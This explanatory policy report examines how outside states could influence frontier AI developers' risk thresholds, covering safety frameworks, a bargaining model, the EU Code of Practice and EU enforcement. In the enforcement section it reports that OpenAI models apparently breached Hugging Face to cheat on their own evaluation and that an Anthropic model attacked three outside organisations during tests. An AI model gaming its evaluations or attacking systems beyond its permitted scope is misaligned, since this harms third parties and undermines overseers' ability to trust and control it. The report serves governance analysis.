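# What leverage middle powers and developing states have over frontier AI developers' risk thresholds

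## Who sets AI risk thresholds, and what it would take for an outside state to move one

Nearly all frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are American or Chinese. Each sets its own risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which it must add safeguards, delay a release or stop development. Thresholds exist for models that can help with biological or chemical weapons, hack, or do the work of AI researchers. A threshold that is too high could lead to harm far outside the developer's home country, but most governments have no part in setting one.

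Some of those governments control things that developers want, such as access to many paying customers, electricity, minerals or chip-making machines. This control gives a state leverage if it can change a company's decision by credibly threatening to withhold what the company needs. Anyone's leverage over a threshold depends first on who writes it and how easily they can rewrite it.

### What the thresholds are and who can change them

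Developers set out their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The three leading American developers all have a threshold for AI that does AI research, because progress could then become too fast for people to check, but they define it differently.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since July 2026, sets a threshold for automated AI research that is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, which a model reaches if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or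 if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets one of its levels at a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team doing research on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds differ more in the consequences of crossing them than in their wording. OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Anthropic lists what it plans to do on its own, including security research, logging of all critical development work and an outside review. It also publishes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but declines to promise to follow them if other developers don't.

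Much of the language in these documents is loose. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. No company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as a pause. The scores measure written commitments, so a company might behave better or worse than its document suggests, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Loose wording is still a problem for a government that wants a threshold lowered, because a company could agree to new wording without changing how it makes decisions.

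AI companies control the wording of the policies that set their risk thresholds, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives any government a vote on changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and chooses some of its directors. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone the chief executive names then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

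Companies use this power often. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included that promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the original policy also committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and made its firmest commitments to delay conditional on competitors. It now promises to hold back a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its rivals at that level can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk while Anthropic has yet to match them. It can still choose to pause in other cases. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while the others carry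 on, the least careful ones set the pace.

OpenAI had moved in the same direction ten months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable protections, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. Under the framework, OpenAI can loosen its requirements in response to a rival only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A state that persuaded either company to adopt a stricter threshold could still lose that gain because of what a third company did.

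### Governments that already have authority

California comes closest to regulating the frameworks directly. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, which must also cover models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues explain that the state can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. California can therefore punish a company for ignoring its threshold, but the company chooses that threshold and can revise it to avoid a violation.

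New York has a comparable law, the RAISE Act. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers, who can meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The US federal government can use export controls to decide which foreigners a developer may serve. Chinese developers answer to the Cyberspace Administration of China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) reports that the agency requires companies to file their algorithms and submit to security assessments.

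Developers have tended to respond to these laws with extra documents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to its usage rules, but the May 2026 document covers "harmful manipulation". Legal requirements therefore seem to have put a related risk back on the list that OpenAI assesses for regulators, although the framework that can oblige it to halt development did not change.

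### Middle powers, developing states and home governments

In this report, a middle power is a state or bloc that has no frontier AI developer of its own but has a market, assets or institutions that matter to those that do. The EU, Japan and South Korea are the usual examples. A country can have an AI industry and still qualify if none of its developers is at the frontier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites South Korean government figures that credit the United States with 59 notable models in 2025, China with 35 and South Korea with eight, and judges the Korean models to be below the best. Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but this report counts it as a middle power because DeepMind's parent company is American.

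Tran uses a narrower term, "technological swing states", for middle powers such as South Korea, Singapore and India that have both technical capacity and room to manoeuvre between Washington and Beijing. According to Tran, their influence comes largely from institutions that can certify and audit systems which the two great powers cannot credibly verify for each other. This is a way to influence procedure, but Tran does not show that any of the three has shifted a company's threshold.

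A developing state here means one with low or middle income per head. Some developing states are also middle powers. India is one, and a poor country with a mineral that chip makers cannot quickly replace would be another under the definitions used here. A poor country with a small market and no such asset has very little to withhold.

A state can also choose whether to press a developer or its home government. If it threatens to close its market to a developer, the company's executives and directors will mostly weigh revenue, delay and reputation. If it threatens to withhold chip-making equipment, it presses the American government and the wider American industry, and the threat can affect a threshold only if Washington then gives its developers an order. A home government weighs different things, including military strength and its standing against rivals, and it can retaliate in ways no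 company can. Brookings expects that even a cautious joint effort by middle powers to build their own AI capacity could lead Washington to threaten licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts or pressure through security relationships. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply much that American AI depends on, such as lithography systems and high-bandwidth memory, but Brookings advises against using these supplies as leverage because that would invite a confrontation.

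### Five objects of bargaining

What a state asks for matters as much as whom it asks. There are five things it might try to change:

- Access to models, meaning whether people in a country can use a model at all. An American export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two Claude models for every user until Washington lifted the controls.
- Deployment terms, the conditions on how and where a company sells, hosts or allows the use of a finished model. In September 2026 OpenAI planned to release its model Astra while at first restricting the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers.
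- Disclosure. SB 53 makes developers publish their frameworks, and Anthropic has undertaken to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.
- The procedure for setting thresholds, which includes who checks the company's reasoning. In April 2026, by the account of Anthropic (2026), the company gave its Trust the power to request outside reviews of those reports and to approve the reviewers.
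- The level of the thresholds. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research. It decided that the line would remain uncrossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically while other causes slowed it, so that overall progress stayed level.

A change in a developer's deployment terms, disclosure or review procedure can leave its risk thresholds untouched. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which covers finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The restrictions on who could use Astra's strongest functions were deployment terms, which OpenAI could impose without altering the definition of Critical. Disclosure doesn't guarantee a strict threshold either, because a company can publish a lax one just as easily. Publication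 may embarrass the company into doing better, but someone still has to criticise it. Review procedure affects the decision more directly, but under Anthropic's policy outside reviewers publish their criticisms while the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final judgement on whether the risk assessment is adequate.

A threshold consists of a capability that the company describes and a duty that follows when a model has it. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite weakened the duty, so a government that compared only the capability descriptions before and after would miss much of the change.

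The first two objects are also easier to move because a company can switch off a feature in one country and leave it on elsewhere. But it usually trains its main model once for all markets, so stopping or delaying training affects its sales in every one.

### The bargaining test

A demand succeeds only if refusing costs the developer more than complying, and if the state would bear the cost of its own threat. Let *C* be the developer's cost of complying, *L* its loss if the state carries out the threat, and *p* the probability, in the developer's eyes, that the state will do so. The developer does better to comply when

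*p* × *L* > *C*.

The second condition affects *p*. If the developer thinks the state would back down rather than accept the harm it would suffer by carrying out its threat, *p* is close to zero and the size of *L* hardly matters.

These numbers are invented to illustrate the test. A developer earns 100 units of revenue a quarter, 20 of them in one foreign market. The government there demands that the company delay its new main model by three months worldwide, and threatens to shut it out of the market if it refuses. The company would keep selling its older models during the delay, so it would lose much less than 100 units. Suppose it would lose 30, partly from missed sales of the new model and partly from customers leaving for a rival.

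| Length of exclusion | Loss if the threat is certain | Expected loss if believed half the time | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 20: refuse | 10: refuse | 30 |
| Two quarters | 40: comply | 20: refuse | 30 |
| Four quarters | 80: comply | 40: comply | 30 |

A market worth 20 percent of revenue is therefore too small to win a three-month delay if the exclusion also lasts only three months. If the company fully believes the threat, the exclusion has to last longer than four and a half months. If the company sees only a 50 percent chance of being excluded, the exclusion has to last longer than nine months. A six-month exclusion (two quarters, the middle row) works only if the company puts the chance of it above 75 percent.

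The figure of 30 is the least certain in the example, and the result depends heavily on it. If a rival were about to release a competing model, the delay might cost 60, and the exclusion would then have to last twice as long in each case. There is little public evidence on what a delay costs. The best recent case is OpenAI's slowdown, which followed the evidence about Astra and an incident in which another of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one kind of training for the models the company meant to deploy next, with its largest planned run still on hold. It mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no sum. So a leading developer will accept some delay when its own systems have alarmed it, but two weeks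 of interrupted training is much less than three months without a new product, and no foreign government had asked for the pause. OpenAI also announced in the statement that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, so it would be redrafting a threshold it had just reached.

Outside states are much more likely to win demands that cost the developer less. Suppose the same government asks only for a confidential safety report, which costs the developer 2 units to prepare. If the company sees a 50% chance that the government will carry out a one-quarter exclusion, its expected loss is 10 units, so it should hand over the report, even though the same threat fails to win the delay. This difference in cost is probably the main reason to expect outside states to obtain disclosure and deployment terms more often than lower thresholds, even where their markets are large.

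Excluding the developer would also hurt the state. Suppose losing the developer's models would cost its businesses 15 units a quarter, or 60 over the year-long exclusion that looked so effective in the table. Once the company has refused, carrying out the exclusion no longer prevents the release. It may lead the company to resume negotiations later or make the state's next threat more believable, but the company knows that a government facing angry businesses may not find that enough. Reprisals from the developer's home government would add to the losses. A state can make itself more credible by passing a law that leaves officials no discretion to back down. It can also improve its outside option, meaning what it can fall back on if there is no deal. Brookings points out that Chinese models close to the frontier are available for download at very low cost. A government that switched to one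 would suffer less from the exclusion, but if the substitute had weaker safeguards, its citizens would be worse protected than before it made the threat.

Delay also costs the developer less if its competitors face the same demand. Part of the 30-unit cost came from customers leaving for a rival, and they have less reason to leave if every rival must also wait. If the cost fell to 15, the threat of a two-quarter exclusion would be enough even if the company thought it only 50% likely to be carried out, because the expected loss would be 20.

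## What the EU Code of Practice decides about thresholds and what it leaves to developers

The EU's AI Act covers every company that sells an advanced model in Europe, wherever it is based, so a developer's rivals face the same rules. The Act requires developers to manage the most serious risks from their models, and the Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they do. Together they settle much of how a developer must set its risk thresholds, but they let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

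### From the AI Act to the Code

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. A model that a developer uses only in-house may therefore escape the rules. This matters for thresholds on automated AI research, because a developer would probably use a model that can automate such research in-house before releasing it.

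Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models and to harm on a large scale. Under Article 51 a model belongs to this class if testing shows that it has such capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that it does. The law also presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) per token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would need

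6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is just over the line.

The figure of 10^25 operations determines which companies have the extra duties. It isn't a risk threshold, because a developer that crosses it does not have to stop or delay anything. It may also become a poor guide to which models are at the frontier. The experts who drafted the Code's part on systemic risk wrote, in a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's copy of it (*Safety & Security Chapter*), that they had expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the figure within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

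Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article sets no maximum level of risk, so a company could reduce a risk somewhat, leave it fairly high and still argue that it had mitigated it.

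The Code fills in the detail, and developers that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Others must use other adequate means. Under Article 55(2), in the copy that the Future of Life Institute publishes, developers that follow harmonised European standards get a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators must start by assuming they comply. Developers can rely on a code only until such a standard exists. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) appear to overstate the Code's legal weight, since both describe adherence to it as bringing the same presumption. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial edition by one of the drafters, reproduces the Code's objectives, which state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could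 therefore still find a signatory in breach of the Act.

### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four specified risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for example that a model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
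- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

It must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

Measure 4.1 of the chapter requires the developer to define systemic risk tiers for each of the four risks. These tiers are levels of model capability that the developer will use to judge whether a risk is acceptable. They must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can already do. Otherwise a developer could keep using a framework after its models had passed the highest tier, with no further warning point. The developer must also outline the safeguards it would need at each tier, so a tier and its safeguards together function as a risk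 threshold.

The developer then applies the tiers with a safety margin, which must allow for the possibility that the model may improve after the tests, that the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and that users may find ways around the safeguards. The developer must judge its overall systemic risk as well as each risk separately, since several tolerable risks could add up to an intolerable one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers often leave out safety margins, and that their frameworks tend to omit overall risk or leave it implicit.

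Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can foresee that they soon will be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going further. It may also have to restrict the model, withhold it or withdraw it from the market. Because the measure covers development as well as sale, a finding of unacceptable risk could delay a model for customers outside Europe. However, the signatory makes that finding itself, using criteria it wrote.

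| Matter | What the Code fixes | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four that everyone must assess | Any further systemic risks it identifies |
| Tiers | Measurable, based on capabilities, with one not yet reached | The capability at which each tier begins |
| Safety margin | Three sources of error to allow for | The size of the margin |
| Safeguards | Must be appropriate and withstand attack | Which ones each tier requires |
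| Decision | No proceeding if the risk is unacceptable | How much risk is acceptable |
| Reporting | Framework and model report go to the AI Office | The reasoning they contain |

Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law commentary site, also interprets the Code to mean that the provider measures risk against its own predetermined criteria. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) concludes that no major regulatory framework, in Europe or elsewhere, has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms.

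The Code sets a minimum for security. Developers must protect an unreleased model against insiders and against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. Models less capable than one that anybody can already download are exempt. The Code sets no comparable figure for how much help with a biological weapon a model may give.

The Code also gives governments no vote on whether a developer proceeds. A developer's framework must describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence that decision, and through what process, but a developer that decides entirely internally can comply by saying so. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, while other governments depend on what the developer publishes, which may be only a summary.

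### A biological tier in practice

A developer could borrow its biological tier from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a research group that evaluates AI models. A model reaches METR's tier when its expert-level guidance makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed in making, acquiring or using a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe this definition.

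The scores in this example are invented. To make its tier measurable, the developer equates it with a score of 60 out of 100 on a set of biology tests. It adopts a 10-point safety margin, so it treats a model that scores 50 as having reached the tier. Under its framework, the risk at that tier is unacceptable unless certain safeguards are in place.

The developer must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before release. It must justify the tier, outline the safeguards and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It must give the AI Office a copy within five business days of approving the framework internally.

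During training, the developer runs quick tests at points it chose in advance, and the model scores 46. The developer expects the finished model to score above 50. Measure 4.2 already applies, because the developer can foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable. Before continuing, it must take steps to keep the risk acceptable. It might filter hazardous biological material out of the remaining training data.

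A full assessment follows before release. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. They also need enough time, and the chapter gives 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Independent evaluators must test the model too, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already qualified as safe, or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must account for the added uncertainty. The finished model scores 52 in this assessment.

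The developer must now treat the tier as reached, and cannot release the model until it has added the safeguards in its framework, checked whether attackers can get around them, and repeated the assessment. METR's template suggests identity checks for users of advanced biological functions, monitoring for misuse, and thousands of hours of searching for a single trick that defeats all the protections. The developer must also define a higher tier, because its framework must always include one the model has not reached. In August 2025, METR noted that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think were treating those models as possibly having reached their equivalents of this tier.

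If the developer judges the remaining risk acceptable, it can release the model without waiting for approval. By release, it must give the AI Office a model report explaining why the risk is acceptable, how large the safety margin was and what would invalidate the reasoning. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office already has an interim report and considers the developer to be acting in good faith.

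After releasing a model, the developer must monitor how people use it and give outside evaluators free access to it. If the model is among the developer's most capable, the developer must normally update the report at least every six months. If the model's involvement leads to someone's death, the developer must submit an initial report within ten days of learning of that involvement.

If the developer instead set its tier at 80 points with the same margin, it would act at 70, and a model scoring 52 would not trigger the safeguards reserved for that tier. The developer would still test the model and report the results, so the AI Office would see the score, but it could sell the model without identity checks. The developer could also start with a tier of 60 and raise it to 80 after seeing the result. It would have to record the change, explain it and send the Office the new version.

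### Whether the AI Office could reject a lax tier

An official who thought 80 was too high could cite several passages in the chapter. Tiers must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The developer must also justify how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, so a number without a convincing argument would not be enough.

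The framework must also be "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that developers already accept. If every rival acted at 50 points, a developer that waited until 70 would struggle to meet that definition. The comparison would be less useful if every developer had chosen a lax tier, but the Office could still cite independent research that supported a lower tier.

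In one of the chapter's recitals, the introductory clauses that guide its interpretation, signatories recognise that they must read the chapter in accordance with any guidance the Office issues on the Act. So the Office could also publish guidance on biological tiers and treat a developer that ignored it as having an inappropriate framework.

The developer could reasonably point out that the chapter never defines "acceptable", and that its glossary describes acceptance criteria as those signatories use to decide whether their own risks are acceptable. The chapter also contains no step at which the Office approves a tier. Earlier drafts gave the Office a clearer role, but the drafters removed that wording.

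The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, dated December 2024, required developers to define a tier of unacceptable risk for every risk they identified. Where possible, the tiers had to follow a fixed scale comparable across companies. They also had to follow any guidance from the AI Office, including on which level of risk was unacceptable. The Office could therefore have recommended 60 points as the threshold, and a signatory that chose 80 would have departed from an explicit commitment.

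The scale was gone by March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explained that it contradicted companies' freedom to define tiers in different ways. The draft still required an unacceptable tier, but only for a selected list of risks. Its example for cyber offence was a model that could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. Developers' criteria also had to align with AI Office guidance where it existed, or with best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies.

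The final text drops the unacceptable tier and keeps only the general recital about guidance. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) still lists "unacceptable risk thresholds" among the Code's requirements, but that description fits the third draft better than the Code that companies signed. The law firm Paul, Weiss observed in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the final version gave less detail on risk frameworks and put more emphasis on general principles.

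In other respects, the final text is stricter than the third draft. The third draft let companies define tiers by harmful outcomes or estimates of risk alone, whereas the final text always requires a measure of capability. The rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk is also firmer. On security, the third draft required at least level SL3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The final text no longer names that level as a requirement, but it keeps a similar minimum through its description of the attackers developers must defend against. RAND's scale gave the drafters an outside benchmark for security, and they may have left the levels for biological and cyber risk open partly because those fields had no equally settled benchmark.

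The AI Office could probably reject a tier that a developer had justified badly or that was far laxer than its competitors'. It would find it much harder to impose its own tier on a developer that had justified its choice well. The Office's best legal argument might rest on the Act itself, because the Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk binds developers regardless of what the Code's drafters removed.

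### What developers asked for and who signed

Developers had ample opportunity to influence the text. The third draft records 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 responses on the first draft and 336 on the second, along with workshops for AI providers. The drafters credited many changes to "stakeholder feedback" without naming anyone, so their notes do not show whether developers prompted the removal of the common scale or the unacceptable tier. The notes give a more specific reason for a change to disclosure. The first draft would have required companies' reports to the AI Office to match the documents they used internally to make decisions, and the drafters removed this requirement after some respondents called it onerous.

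Companies also wanted more time. Verfassungsblog reported in July 2025 that they were pressing the EU for a two-year pause in enforcement.

According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, participants also disagreed over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal attention to matters such as fundamental rights. The second draft would have required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The final list of four mandatory risks leaves it out, and fundamental rights appear mainly among the broader types of risk that developers must consider when they look for additional risks.

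Most of the leading American developers signed the code. Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that the first group of signatories included about 26 companies. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI, but no major Chinese developer. Many of the other signatories are smaller firms that the safety chapter probably doesn't affect, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of the code's influence on frontier models.

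Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code of practice* reports that xAI said it supports AI safety but called the copyright provisions "an over-reach".

Signing also offered commercial advantages. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A developer that refused would have had to prove compliance some other way, with less legal certainty. These incentives make the signatures weak evidence that developers would accept a stricter threshold. The safety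 chapter requires staff, testing and paperwork, but a signatory that already has a framework can keep its existing thresholds if it can justify them. The EU did not ask for a binding limit on biological or cyber capability, which could have cost a developer months of sales.

Of the five objects of bargaining, the Code changed disclosure, the procedure for setting thresholds, and outside evaluators' access to models. It did not itself change the public's access to models, deployment terms, or the level of the thresholds.

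## EU enforcement since August 2026 and its effect outside Europe

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Over the next four months, it sent developers several rounds of questions and began preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. By early December, neither company had faced anything stronger than a request for information.

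### What the AI Office can do, and with how many people

The main powers, which 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, come from four articles of the Act:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model and require the developer to give it access.
- Under Article 93, it can require a developer to correct a breach or reduce a systemic risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal.
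- Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Stan notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that refusing to supply information is itself grounds for a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, which include the leading developers.

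A fine of this size is much more likely to make a developer disclose information than adopt a stricter threshold. The hypothetical developer in the earlier bargaining example earned 100 units a quarter, or 400 a year, so its largest possible fine would be 12 units. Delaying its new model by three months to meet a stricter threshold would cost it 30 units, so it would rather pay the fine, even if it were certain to be fined. A confidential safety report would cost it only 2 units, so it should provide one if it thinks the chance of the full fine is greater than one in six. Repeated fines could make the delay the less expensive choice, but each would take time to impose.

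A developer has more to lose from a restriction on its model under Article 93. As the example showed, a long enough exclusion from a large market can cost more than the delay. A threat therefore probably has to involve access to the European market to make a developer change a threshold.

Article 93 also offers a less drastic route, which is the closest thing in the Act to a formal procedure for bargaining over a threshold. Before the Commission orders any measures, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. For instance, a developer that feared a restriction could offer to apply its biological safeguards at a lower test score.

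The detailed rules for evaluations and fines came slightly later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation in force since 10 August covers the appointment of outside experts and lets developers see the Commission's file and respond in writing to its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. The regulation's recitals, published on EUR-Lex, call for the Commission to specify the technical means and conditions of access to a model. These safeguards should help a decision survive in court, but they make a quick fine unlikely.

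The AI Office has few staff for the job. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave the European Parliament slightly different figures of more than 140 staff in the whole Office and over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

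The AI Office has trouble hiring more staff because AI companies pay much more. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. The Office had not found a lead scientific adviser at the time, but it has since appointed one. It can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whose appointment was announced in the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can formally alert the Office to a systemic risk. With this many people, the Office can probably examine a few models closely, but it will have to rely on developers' own documents for most of its information.

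### The requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He says the Office assumed in its requests that companies had used the first year to prepare their documents. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

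Virkkunen described the questions to the EU policy news outlet Euractiv. Its article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how they monitor its use after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. A company that ignores a first request can expect a second, and then a fine if it still does not answer.

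These questions are about disclosure and procedure, so a developer could answer all of them fully without reconsidering how capable a model must be before stronger safeguards apply.

The Office then turned to two incidents from the summer. In one, OpenAI's models apparently breached Hugging Face in July to cheat on their own evaluation. In the other, an Anthropic model attacked three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post, although Euractiv has also reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act.

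Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said in an interview that some Chinese companies had received requests too, according to a summary in InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026). No major Chinese developer had signed the Code, so the Act reached companies that the voluntary commitments did not cover.

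In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Of the questions made public, the one about changes to risk assessment comes closest to addressing risk thresholds, since a company might have to explain why an incident had not led it to revise them.

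On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The Act exempts research done before a model goes on the market, which gives OpenAI and Anthropic a serious legal defence. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

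The Commission has other arguments. One of the OpenAI models was Sol, which Stan calls the company's flagship, and a developer would find it harder to claim a pre-market exemption for a model it was already selling. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks a real company is plainly operating outside the laboratory. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and neither company intended these attacks.

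The scope of the exemption matters more for risk thresholds than the size of any fine. If it covers everything before release, the EU could not question a company about a model that automates AI research until the company had decided to sell it.

### What the Office would still not control

Even when companies answer every question, the Office still judges them by criteria the companies wrote. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) shows how much a developer can decide before anyone compares a result with a threshold. OpenAI trained its Astra model to refuse dangerous requests, and such a model may refuse a task in a capability test. If the testers count the refusal as a failure, the model looks less capable and may appear to be below the threshold. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, the more cautious choice, but no rule required this. A rival could count them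 as failures and report a lower score for an equally dangerous model.

Martino Lena proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points in a model's development where such judgements arise, and require every developer to explain its decision at each. She does not want the Office to dictate those decisions, because she doubts that regulators can set fixed safety standards for technology that moves this fast. Her proposal would make it easier to compare thresholds and to criticise a developer whose thresholds are unusually lax.

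Uuk summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups and researchers call on the Office to use every power it has, including removal from the market, and to build the capacity to check what developers report about their evaluations and computing power.

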